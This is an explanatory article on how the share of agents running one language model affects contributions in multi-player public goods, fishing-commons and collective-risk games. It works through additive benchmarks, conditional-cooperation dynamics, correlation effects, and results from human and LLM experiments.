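# How the share of agents running one model affects contributions in multi-player public goods games

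## What does it mean to vary the share of one model in a group?

A public goods game is an economic experiment in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits every member, including those who paid nothing. Economists have long run these games with people to learn when groups manage to provide things, like clean air, that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. Researchers now also run them with AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude). Each agent reads the rules and the record of earlier rounds as text and replies with a decision.

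Several or all of the AI agents in a group may run the same model, a situation with no close counterpart in groups of people. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents meeting in strategic settings already often share a model family, partly because users want one of the few most capable models. The question is how contributions change as one model's share of the group rises from zero to 100%.

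### The three games

The simplest of the games is the linear public goods game. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, opens his survey of the human experiments with a bare version of it. Four students receive five dollars each. Each puts some amount, possibly nothing, into an envelope; the experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the total and splits it equally among the four. In general form, $N$ members each start with an endowment $e$, member $i$ contributes $x_i$, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by $r$ before splitting it:

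$$\text{payoff}_i = e - x_i + m\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N), \qquad m = \frac{r}{N}$$

The per-member return $m$ is what each member receives from one unit contributed by anyone. In Ledyard's example $m$ is one half, so a dollar in the envelope brings 50 cents back to the student who gave it and $1.50 in total to the other three. The game is a dilemma when $m$ is below 1 (so the giver loses) and $N$ times $m$ is above 1 (so the group gains).

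In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave language models almost the same game, with 100 points each and an all-or-nothing choice. If all four members contribute, the pot doubles from 400 points to 800 and each member ends with 200. If one member keeps its 100 points, the pot doubles from 300 to 600 and each member receives 150, so the three contributors end with 150 and the free-rider ends with 250. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 100.

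Free-riding raised that member's earnings by 50 points, and would have done so whatever the others chose, because a member gets back only 50 points from its own contribution of 100. Economists call such free-riding a dominant choice. But if all four members free-ride, each ends with 100 points instead of the 200 they would have had if everyone had contributed. Each withheld contribution lowers the group's total by 100 points.

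Ledyard puts typical contributions in his example at 40% to 60% of the full amount, so people neither play as this reasoning predicts nor all give everything. The temptation to hold back also depends on the multiplier. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, set it at 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 in a three-player game for language models. A player who contributes ten units loses a net 6.3 units at the lowest setting and only a third of a unit at the highest, so the sacrifice can differ greatly between two public goods games.

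In a common-pool resource game, members take from a shared resource instead of giving to one, and taking less counts as contributing. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of its scenarios, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, the catches become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses permanently. An agent's payoff is its total catch over the run, which lasts at most twelve months.

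Because the fish regrow, what the group takes in one month affects how much it can take later. If the stock $h$ doubles each month, the group can take at most $h/2$ and still start the next month with $h$, which means ten tons per agent when the lake is full. Suppose the five agents take twelve tons each instead. They leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons again and empty the lake. In the linear game, a round of free-riding loses the group only that round's surplus, unless the members react to it. Here it also reduces what the group can take in every later round. For the same reason, even a purely selfish agent would hold back if it had the lake to itself.

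The collective-risk game adds a target. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced it to study whether people will pay to avert a shared disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran it with language models: six players hold 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds, toward a target of 120. For a group with target $T$, a player who has contributed $x_i$ in all ends with

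- $e - x_i$ if the group's total reaches $T$;
- $e - x_i$ with probability $1 - p$, and nothing with probability $p$, if the total falls short.

The target makes the value of a contribution depend on the current total. Two units that raise the pool from 118 to 120 let everyone keep their remaining money, but they are wasted if the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability $1 - p$, an average of 4 units when the risk $p$ is 90% and 36 when it is 10%. The two plans have equal average payoffs at a risk of 50%, and below that the group does better on average by giving nothing.

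Another difference from the linear game is that a selfish player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to give. If the other five players will each give exactly 20 and the risk is 90%, the sixth does far better by giving 20 too, because the group would otherwise miss its target. If the other five will give nothing, the sixth should give nothing as well.

### Instances, shares and blocs

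An instance is one running agent built on a given model. Two instances of a model share weights (the numbers set in training), but they are not exact copies, because they may have different prompts, histories in the game and random draws when they generate text. According to Kundu and colleagues, an exact copy would need the same base model, the same quantization (the numerical precision at which the weights are stored), the same surrounding agent software and the same prompt.

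A group of agents running one model can contain both contributors and free-riders through random sampling alone. Li and Shirado had o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, play the one-shot game 100 times with identical instructions, and it contributed in 20 of those trials. If four instances each contributed independently at that rate, all four would make the same choice only about 41% of the time.

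Prompts can make instances of the same model differ even more. Piatti and colleagues let four agents running GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, settle into sharing the resource for three months. They then added a fifth agent on the same model, told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. Counting agents by model would not distinguish the newcomer from the other four.

A model's share is $k/N$, where $k$ is the number of group members that are instances of the model and $N$ is the group size. In a single-model group, all members run the same model, as in the standard GovSim set-up; a mixed group has two or more models. The instances of one model in a mixed group form a bloc, whether or not there is any agreement among them or they know that they have anything in common.

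A composition sweep is an experiment that replaces instances of one model with instances of another, one seat at a time, and leaves the game unchanged. A group of four has five possible compositions. The last two columns below show the payoffs when the pot is doubled, under the simplifying assumption that every instance of A contributes its 100 points and every instance of B keeps them.

| Seats: A / B | Share of A | Other A instances that each A meets | Points per A | Points per B |
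|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4 | 0 | – | – | 100 |
| 1 / 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 / 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 / 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 150 | 250 |
| 4 / 0 | 1 | 3 | 200 | – |

A single instance of A loses half its points. Two instances end with as many points as they would have if nobody contributed. Three end with more, but the one free-rider in their group earns more than they do. At every share in the table, any one instance of A could gain 50 points by not contributing while the other instances still did.

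Li and Shirado ran this five-step design with GPT-4o and o1, with 100 groups of each composition playing ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues did the equivalent for their six-player target game. They paired five models in every possible way, gave the first model of each pair between one and five seats, and used single-model groups for the cases where it would have zero or all six.

Many mixed-group experiments do not test every share a model could have. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) includes an arena where five models hold one seat each in games such as cleaning a river, and compares the results with those of single-model teams. Each model's share is therefore either one fifth or one, and the other four seats all change at once. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) came closer to covering the range in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, which uses the fishing game. They seated DeepSeek-V3,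 a large open-weight model, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in ratios of four to one and two to three, which are two of the four possible mixes.

### What a change of share changes

Replacing one B with one A looks like a single intervention. It can alter the outcome in at least three ways.

Varying one model's share most obviously changes the mix of habits in the group. If instances of A tend to give and instances of B tend not to, a group with more of A will collect more, even if no member reacts to anything. The effect always depends on both models, because each added instance of A replaces an instance of B. Adding A could lower contributions if it replaces a generous model and raise them if it replaces a stingy one.

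The swap can also change what the other agents see. Chaudhuri's *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (2010) reports that many people are conditional cooperators, whose contributions rise and fall with what they believe the group gives on average. Language-model agents could respond similarly, because in Li and Shirado's repeated game each agent reads how many of the others contributed in the last round and what it earned itself. In a group of four, swapping one seat therefore replaces one player's decisions and, from the second round on, can change what the other three agents read before they choose.

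Such responses are hard to detect in single-model groups. Huynh and colleagues observe that when every agent runs the same model, an agent that adjusts to its circumstances and one that follows a fixed rule may produce the same record of play. A model that gives two units every round in such a group might be matching the other players, or it might give two units whatever they did. Telling these apart requires grouping the model with other models or scripted players.

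Finally, a larger share may tie the members' decisions more closely together. Instances with the same weights may read a situation the same way and make the same slip in the same round, even if none of them knows what the others run. (Whether an agent that does know would contribute more on that account is a further matter.)

This kind of link can change how often a group succeeds without changing its average contribution. Suppose six players in the target game have each paid exactly their share so far, and each has a one-in-ten chance of skipping the final payment. All six pay about 53% of the time if the skips are independent, but 90% of the time if the players always act alike. The expected total is the same in both cases, but the linked group reaches the target more often because reaching it requires all six payments. In the linear game, the same link would not change average earnings,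 because each missing contribution costs the group the same amount whether or not others are missing too.

A curve of contributions against the model's share combines these effects, so its shape is hard to interpret without knowing what each agent gave and when.

Three questions about that curve matter most. The first is whether each swapped agent changes the total by about the same amount, or whether most of the change happens at one particular composition. The second is whether a bloc sustains cooperation, with its members still giving alongside free-riders and perhaps getting them to contribute, or whether its members cut back once they see that others are not contributing. The third is how mixed groups fail. In a linear game, cooperation can decay gradually as contributors withdraw. A fishery may look healthy for a month or two before it empties, and a group with a target can stay on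 track for nine rounds and then lose its savings because of one missed contribution in the tenth.

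## What shape should the curve have if every agent decides separately?

The simplest assumption is that an agent plays the same way whoever else is in its group. Suppose instances of A contribute 90 of their 100 points on average when all four members run A, and instances of B contribute 20 when all four run B. A group with one A should then average 37.5 points per member, a group with two should average 55, and a group with three 72.5. In general, if $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the averages in the two single-model groups,

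$$C(k) = \frac{k}{N}\,C_A + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) C_B$$

This straight line is the additive benchmark. Switching one seat from B to A changes the average by $(C_A - C_B)/N$, here 17.5 points, no matter how many seats A already has.

A group average can fall on the line by accident even when both models' instances behave differently in mixed groups. If the A instances in an evenly split group drop from 90 points to 60 while the B instances rise from 20 to 50, the average is still 55. A proper test therefore compares what each model's instances gave in the mixed group with what they gave among themselves.

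Several things can move the curve off the line, or produce surprising results while it stays on the line, without any instance knowing which model the others run.

### Contributors who respond to each other

Suppose $k$ members of the group are conditional contributors. Each gives a fixed amount $a$ plus a fraction $s$ of what the other members gave on average, with all amounts measured as shares of the endowment. The remaining $N-k$ members give nothing. If every conditional contributor gives $c$, then each one sees $k-1$ others giving $c$ among its $N-1$ companions, so the average it responds to is $c(k-1)/(N-1)$. Contributions stop changing when

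$$c = a + s\,\frac{k-1}{N-1}\,c \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad c = \frac{a}{1 - s\,\frac{k-1}{N-1}}$$

With $N=4$, $a=0.1$ and $s=0.9$, four conditional contributors each give their whole endowment. If a free-rider replaces one of them, the other three end up giving a quarter of theirs. The table also includes a weaker response, with $a$ and $s$ both 0.5, for which a group of four conditional contributors still gives everything.

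| Conditional contributors | Each gives (s = 0.9) | Group mean (s = 0.9) | Group mean (s = 0.5) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the strong response, the first free-rider causes 81% of the fall from full contribution to none. The free-rider's own missing contribution makes up only 25 of those 81 percentage points. The rest comes from the other three agents cutting back, then cutting back again in response to each other's cuts. With the weaker response, the curve is still below the straight line, but by much less.

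This effect takes several rounds to develop. If everyone responds to the previous round and the three contributors start by giving everything, they give 0.70 in the second round, 0.52 in the third and 0.41 in the fourth, and their contributions keep falling toward 0.25. The group's first-round average is 0.75, which is on the straight line. A one-shot game would therefore not show the effect, and an average over ten rounds would be 0.33, which mixes the early rounds with the later ones.

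A single agent has less effect in a larger group. Among 100 members with the same strong response, one free-rider lowers the others' contributions only to 0.92. But if a quarter of the members free-ride, the group average still falls to 0.23, so the curve against the model's *share* keeps roughly the same shape.

The curve can also bulge above the straight line. Let A match 90% of the others' average but give nothing on its own account ($a=0$), and let B always give everything. Four instances of A settle at zero. If B replaces one of them, the other three rise to 0.75, and the group average is 0.81 instead of the 0.25 on the line. In a single-model group, this version of A would be hard to tell from a committed free-rider. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel point out in *One Bad Apple* (2009), an early draft of their study of mixed groups, that a human conditional cooperator among low contributors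 also looks like a free-rider.

### Sorting people by type

Experiments that sort people by their willingness to contribute test the additive benchmark well because they can keep the same pool of people and change only who plays with whom. Regrouping would not change the overall average if nobody's contribution depended on who else was in the group, but sorting should raise it if the curve sags. In the example above with $s=0.9$, two evenly split groups average 0.07. Sorting the same eight players into one group of four contributors and one of four free-riders raises the average to 0.50.

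Sorting raised contributions in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (Gächter and Thöni, 2005), an experiment with Swiss students. The students first played a single round in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a per-member return of 0.6, not knowing that their choice would affect what came next. The experimenters then grouped the top three contributors together, then the next three, and so on, and told the students what their new partners had contributed. Over ten more rounds, students in sorted groups contributed an average of 13.9 tokens per round, compared with 9.5 in randomly composed groups.

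The most cooperative third of the sorted groups gave 18.4 tokens on average, compared with 14.1 for the best third of the random groups. The middle third of the sorted groups gave 15.0, although its members had given only 10.1 in the ranking round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many of these people were willing to cooperate but wary of free-riders, and relaxed once they found none in their group.

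The bottom groups are harder to explain by type alone. Their members gave 0.8 tokens in the ranking round but roughly 8 in the repeated game, judging from the other averages, before contributions collapsed in the final round. Gächter and Thöni offer one possible explanation: free-riders who know there is nobody to exploit have to cooperate with each other to earn anything. So the endpoint for a "selfish" type needn't be zero, and an experimenter has to measure it in the repeated game rather than infer it from a one-shot choice.

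These students also knew how the groups had been formed, which could explain some of the gain. *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments* (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe, 2007) makes it less likely that this knowledge explains all of it. The researchers grouped people by how much they contributed, and according to de Oliveira and colleagues, the participants did not know this. In an earlier version of the study (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues, 2004), cooperators contributed significantly more under this sorting than under random matching. In the published paper, Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues attribute the familiar decline in contributions in randomly formed groups to cooperators giving less after repeatedly meeting free-riders.

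Sorting people by type doesn't always raise cooperation. Gächter and Thöni mention an experiment by Ockenfels and Weimann that sorted people by their behaviour over ten rounds and found no effect. Behaviour in a repeated game is a poor guide to type, since a free-rider may contribute for strategic reasons and a cooperator may have stopped contributing. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, a survey of 62 papers by Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), likewise concludes that one-shot games separate cooperators from free-riders better than repeated games do. It also finds that cooperators are highly sensitive to free-riders, whether people choose their own groups or the experimenter assigns them.

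De Oliveira and colleagues ran the closest human counterpart to a composition sweep. They asked each participant how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. They classed people who always answered zero or close to it as selfish, and people whose answers rose with the others' contributions as conditional cooperators. On a later day, 102 of the participants played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a per-member return of 0.5. The groups contained zero, one, two or three conditional cooperators, and about half the participants knew their group's make-up. The table shows the average first-round contributions from the 2009 draft next to straight lines drawn between the endpoints.

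| Conditional cooperators | Make-up known | Straight line | Make-up unknown | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.89 | 5.89 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 9.26 | 5.94 | 6.14 |
| 2 | 9.06 | 12.63 | 8.25 | 7.83 |
| 3 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

At first sight, this matches the theory's prediction. The curve for people who did not know their group's make-up stayed close to the line because they had nothing to respond to yet, while those who knew it could anticipate what the others would do, and their curve dips below the line.

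I would be tempting fate to lean on that contrast, though, because the sag was partly there before anyone learned anything.

The three-cooperator groups in the "known" condition had averaged 13.78 tokens in a single round before they learned their make-up, and the groups with one cooperator had averaged 3.93. The cells are also small, and the one that averaged 16.00 had nine people. In the published version, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) report that their results are not sensitive to information about types.

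In the published version, De Oliveira and colleagues find that selfish players lower a group's contributions both by giving less themselves and by inducing conditional cooperators to give less. The second effect grows with the number of selfish players, and it would bend the curve away from the additive benchmark, which allows only for the first. It is unclear how sharp the bend is. The 2009 draft describes the damage as gradual, and its statistical model fits about equally well with one constant effect per added cooperator as with a separate effect for each group composition. But that model controls for how much people expected the others to give, and a bend would arise through those expectations.

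Experimental results also differ on whether groups of only conditional cooperators keep contributing. Burlando and Guala (2005) found high and fairly stable contributions in such groups, while de Oliveira and colleagues found that contributions declined. Under the formula, a small difference in behaviour could produce both results. A group of only conditional cooperators settles at $a/(1-s)$, so with $a=0.1$ it gives everything when $s$ is 0.9 but only half when $s$ is 0.8. If $a$ is zero and $s$ is 0.9, contributions fall by a tenth each round towards zero, even though no member is selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) similarly concludes, from simulations based on people's stated preferences, that cooperation can decline because most people prefer to give somewhat less than others do.

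Contributions depend on the starting amount, $a$, as well as the response to others, $s$. In *Sustaining cooperation through self-sorting*, Hauge, Brekke and colleagues (2018) let people choose groups that had committed money to charity, and those groups sustained cooperation better. The people who chose them gave more at any given level of contributions by others, but their giving did not rise more steeply as others gave more. They therefore have a higher $a$ and the same $s$. Doubling $a$ doubles contributions at every composition until contributions reach the endowment.

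### When a small change tips the outcome

So far the curve has tracked contributions. To show whether an agent gains by contributing at each composition, we can use a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). It applies to choices between two options, such as whether to wear a hockey helmet, where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. In a public goods game, the horizontal axis is the number of *other* people who contribute. One curve shows the payoff from contributing, and a second shows the payoff from not contributing.

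In the four-player game with a doubled pot, the payoff curves for contributors and free-riders are both straight lines that rise by 50 points for each other player who contributes. The free-rider's line is always 50 points higher, so an agent that switches to whichever choice earns more points will stop contributing, whatever the group's composition.

The diagram also shows how many agents must contribute for the contributors to do better than if nobody did. Each of $k$ contributors gets back $km$ for every unit it gives, so they come out ahead when $k$ is greater than $1/m$. That takes three contributors in the doubled-pot game. In the three-player game that Huynh and colleagues used, it takes all three players at a multiplier of 1.1 but only two at 2.0 or 2.9. A bloc of that size profits from its own contributions even if agents running the other model give nothing, although each member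 would still earn more by free-riding.

A target makes the payoff lines for paying and refusing cross. In a simplified version of the six-player target game at a 90% risk, each player pays either 20 units or nothing. A player averages 2 units by paying and 4 by refusing, unless all five others pay, in which case paying leaves 20 units and refusing still averages 4. Everyone paying and nobody paying are therefore both stable, and a group can tip from one to the other.

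The success rate can jump even if no agent reacts to anything. Suppose a group of six needs 120 units to succeed, and each instance of A contributes 24 units over the game while each instance of B contributes 12. With $k$ instances of A, the group's total is $72 + 12k$, which is a straight line. A group with three instances of A contributes 108 units and a group with four contributes 120, so replacing one B with an A raises the success rate from zero to 100%. If the total also varies between runs, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 units, the success rate is about 2% with two instances of A, 16% with three, 50% with four, 84% with five and 98% with six. Comparing these rates with a straight line between the two single-model *success rates* would wrongly suggest that the models had affected each other. The additive benchmark applies to contributions, and the expected success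 rate has to be calculated from those.

When the shared stock regrows, replacing one agent can have an even larger effect. In the five-agent fishing game, suppose the lake starts full, each instance of A always takes ten tons a month, and each instance of B takes twelve. Five instances of A can fish for all twelve months and catch 600 tons. If B replaces one of them, the group takes 52 tons a month, only two more than the lake can replace, and empties the lake in the fifth month after catching 248 tons. If B replaces the other four as well, the lake is empty in the third month and the total catch is 160 tons. The first replacement therefore reduces the catch by 352 tons, and the next four reduce it by another 88 in total.

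That cliff depends on agents taking the same catch each month even as the fish run out. If the same mixed group took 52% of the fish in the lake each month, the stock would shrink by only 4% a month, and about 61 tons would remain after a year.

### When instances make the same choice at the same time

Agents can decide separately and still tend to make the same decisions. Let each of $N$ agents contribute with probability $q$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. The expected number of contributors is $Nq$ whatever the correlation. The variance of that number is

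$$\text{Var} = N\,q(1-q)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

because each agent adds $q(1-q)$ and each pairing with another agent adds $\rho$ times as much. With six agents and $q=0.9$, the average is 5.4 contributors in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from 0.73 when they are independent to 1.8 when they always match.

In the earlier six-player example, correlation raised the success rate from 53% to 90% because the group needed all six contributions. If four are enough, independent agents succeed 98% of the time, but perfectly correlated agents still succeed only 90% of the time because they all lapse together and none can make up for another.

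Sharing weights doesn't by itself produce this correlation. If several instances receive exactly the same prompt and make independent random draws, their first-round choices are independent, however similar the instances are. The correlation appears across *different* situations, when some wording or circumstance makes every instance more likely to contribute and another makes every instance less likely. If the probability of contributing has mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$ across situations, the correlation is

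$$\rho = \frac{v}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}$$

Suppose a model contributes 100% of the time under half of the prompts and 80% of the time under the rest. Its average is 90%, and the correlation between the choices of two agents given the same prompt is 0.11. If the model always contributes under nine prompts out of ten and never under the tenth, the average is the same but the correlation is 1. An experiment that repeats one prompt a hundred times cannot detect the correlation in either case, so the prompts have to vary from group to group. Later rounds are less informative, because agents that have read the same record of play may make similar choices even if they run different models.

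Mixing models can change how often everyone or no one contributes without changing the average. Suppose six agents each run one of two models. Each model contributes 90% of the time, all its instances act alike, and the two models choose independently. The average is 5.4 contributors for every mix of the two models, so the contribution curve is flat. But all six agents contribute 90% of the time in a single-model group and only 81% of the time in a mixed group, where both models have to contribute. The chance that nobody contributes falls from 10% in a single-model group to 1% in a mixed group.

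## Do groups made of a single model keep contributing?

People playing a repeated public goods game usually start by giving about half of what they have, then give less as the rounds go on. Groups of agents that all run one model rarely follow this pattern. Depending on the model, they may increase to full contribution, repeat their first choice until the end, or give nothing. The contributions of these single-model groups are the two endpoints of the additive benchmark.

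### Ten rounds with one model in every seat

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models (which anyone can download) in several classic experiments, filling every seat with the same model. In the public goods game, four agents received 20 points in each of ten rounds. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 points and the group received 1.6. Eleven models completed enough games to compare, with 30 runs each.

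The table shows their average contributions as a fraction of the endowment. The last column shows how often each model cooperated with itself in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between private and joint gain. The numbers ending in B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
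|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

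Seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three stayed level, and one, Qwen3 32B, declined. Qwen3 32B had contributed only 0.15 at the start, so no model reproduced the human pattern of starting with a fair contribution and then giving less. Eight models started within 0.10 of the human average, which Bin Tareaf puts at 0.50, but by round ten none was within 0.10 of the human figure of 0.15. Simulated conditional contributors, programmed with a rule from human experiments, went from contributing 0.48 to 0.07 in the same game.

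In the formula for conditional contributors, a small increase in $a$ can make a group's contributions rise instead of fall. When members give $a$ plus a fraction $s$ of what the others gave, their contributions gradually move toward $a/(1-s)$. If $a$ is 0.02 and $s$ is 0.9, a group that starts at 0.50 falls to 0.32 by round ten. If $a$ is 0.1 instead, the same group rises to 0.81, close to where Phi-3, Mistral and the larger Qwen2.5 ended.

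Rising contributions in a single-model group are weak evidence about how the model would respond to free-riders in a mixed group, because a model that raises its contribution a little every round, whatever the others do, would produce much the same pattern.

The results for single-model groups also determine how much the additive benchmark predicts contributions will change as one model replaces another. It predicts that each Gemma 2 agent replaced by Qwen3 32B will lower the final-round average contribution by about a quarter of the endowment. If Llama 3.1 replaces Gemma 2 instead, it predicts that the average will barely change and will stay near full contribution.

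Neither a model's size nor its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma predicts how much it contributes by the end of the public goods game. Within the Qwen3 family, final contributions fall with size, from the whole endowment at 4B and 8B to half at 14B and nothing at 32B, but in the Qwen2.5 family the larger model contributes more. Qwen3 32B cooperated in 95% of its prisoner's dilemma rounds but contributed nothing by the end of the public goods game, while Qwen3 4B never cooperated in the dilemma and always contributed its whole endowment. All of these models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf notes that results from them don't establish how frontier models behave.

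### When agents can punish or reward each other

People usually contribute more when they can pay to punish free-riders. In another version of the game, Bin Tareaf let each agent spend up to ten points punishing any other agent, and each point took three from the target. Final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall more in models that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84 across eleven models). Qwen3 8B and 14B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

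Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since agents may also punish more because contributions are already falling. The comparison between games with and without punishment is better evidence, but Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 already gave nearly everything without punishment, so it could hardly have raised their contributions. Human groups without punishment end up giving so little that their contributions have much more room to rise.

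Agents that can reward as well as punish each other seem to prefer rewarding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven instances of one model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose whether to join a group with sanctions or one without, and then how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's fund. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

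The fund grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members of that group split it, so the per-member return depended on how many had joined. The return was 0.23 with all seven in one group and 0.8 with only two. The agents saw anonymised records of everyone's recent choices, could not talk, and had no assigned goal.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Chose sanctions | Pattern |
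|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | >99% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 59% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 98% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 98% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 70% | Unstable |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 100% | No change |
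| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43% | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 48% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 28% | Increasingly defecting |

The last column uses the four patterns that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish. The increasingly cooperative models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. Agents running o1-mini abandoned the sanctioning group and eventually gave nothing, often explaining that free-riding earned the most where nobody could punish it. With its reasoning length set to low or medium, o3-mini kept contributing about ten tokens. The unstable models swung between giving and withholding.

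Average contributions can hide these differences. Agents running o1-preview and o3-mini at its low setting gave almost the same amount on average, but o1-preview nearly always gave either at least 15 tokens or at most five, while o3-mini nearly always gave an amount in between. A newcomer who cuts back after meeting a free-rider would fare very differently in the two groups.

Sanctions do not explain the ranking. At the medium setting, o3-mini chose the sanctioning group every time but gave only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini chose it 59% of the time and gave 15. People in the original human experiment punished about 1.7 times for every reward. No model punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. This preference for rewards may explain why these four conventional models did not show the damage that Bin Tareaf found in a game that offered only punishment. That is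 a guess, because the two experiments share no models.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models such as o1-mini cooperate less than conventional ones. The table supports this on average, but all the reasoning models come from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting were each run only once. The reasoning models mostly fail to reach high contributions, but only some of them free-ride, and o3-mini at its medium setting never did.

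### One round or many

Newer models free-ride with or without reasoning when they play only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, a small Qwen3 model and the older GPT-4o in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with a per-member return of 0.5. All the recent models defected consistently, including the Qwen3 model and the version of Gemini that answered without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other dilemmas but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

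The figures average over games with every combination of these models. But in a single round, an agent has no earlier play to react to, so it should contribute about the same amount when all the other players run the same model as it does. Groups made of a single model would then contribute nothing or almost nothing for most of these models.

GPT-4o also played in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where it gave 13.7 tokens out of 20 and never gave five or fewer. Its agents nearly always shared one fund there, so they got back about 0.23 for each token they gave, less than half the return in *CoopEval*. The payoffs for a single round therefore can't explain why GPT-4o was more generous than in *CoopEval*. Repetition and instructions are more plausible explanations.

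Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute. In the three-player game, each player earns 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2. Suppose the other players stop contributing for good after any free-riding. A player who free-rides gains half a point now and loses half a point in every later round. If each round leads to another with probability $\delta$, the player can expect $\delta/(1-\delta)$ more rounds, so contributing pays when

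$$0.5 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge 0.5$$

Tewolde and colleagues set the probability of another round at 0.8, which means four more rounds on average. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. The average payoff over the four dilemmas rose from 0.07 in a single round to 0.59 with repetition. It was only 0.23 to 0.32 when players changed partners every round and could look up each other's records. The calculation shows that selfish players can sustain contributions in the repeated game, but they may not do so, because mutual free-riding is also stable.

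Repetition can't fully explain GPT-4o's behaviour, because it often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game, as did GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. The remaining possible explanation is the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had no stated goal. Bin Tareaf tested a similar change in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without altering the number of rounds. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B never cooperated when given a self-interested persona, but otherwise cooperated every time.

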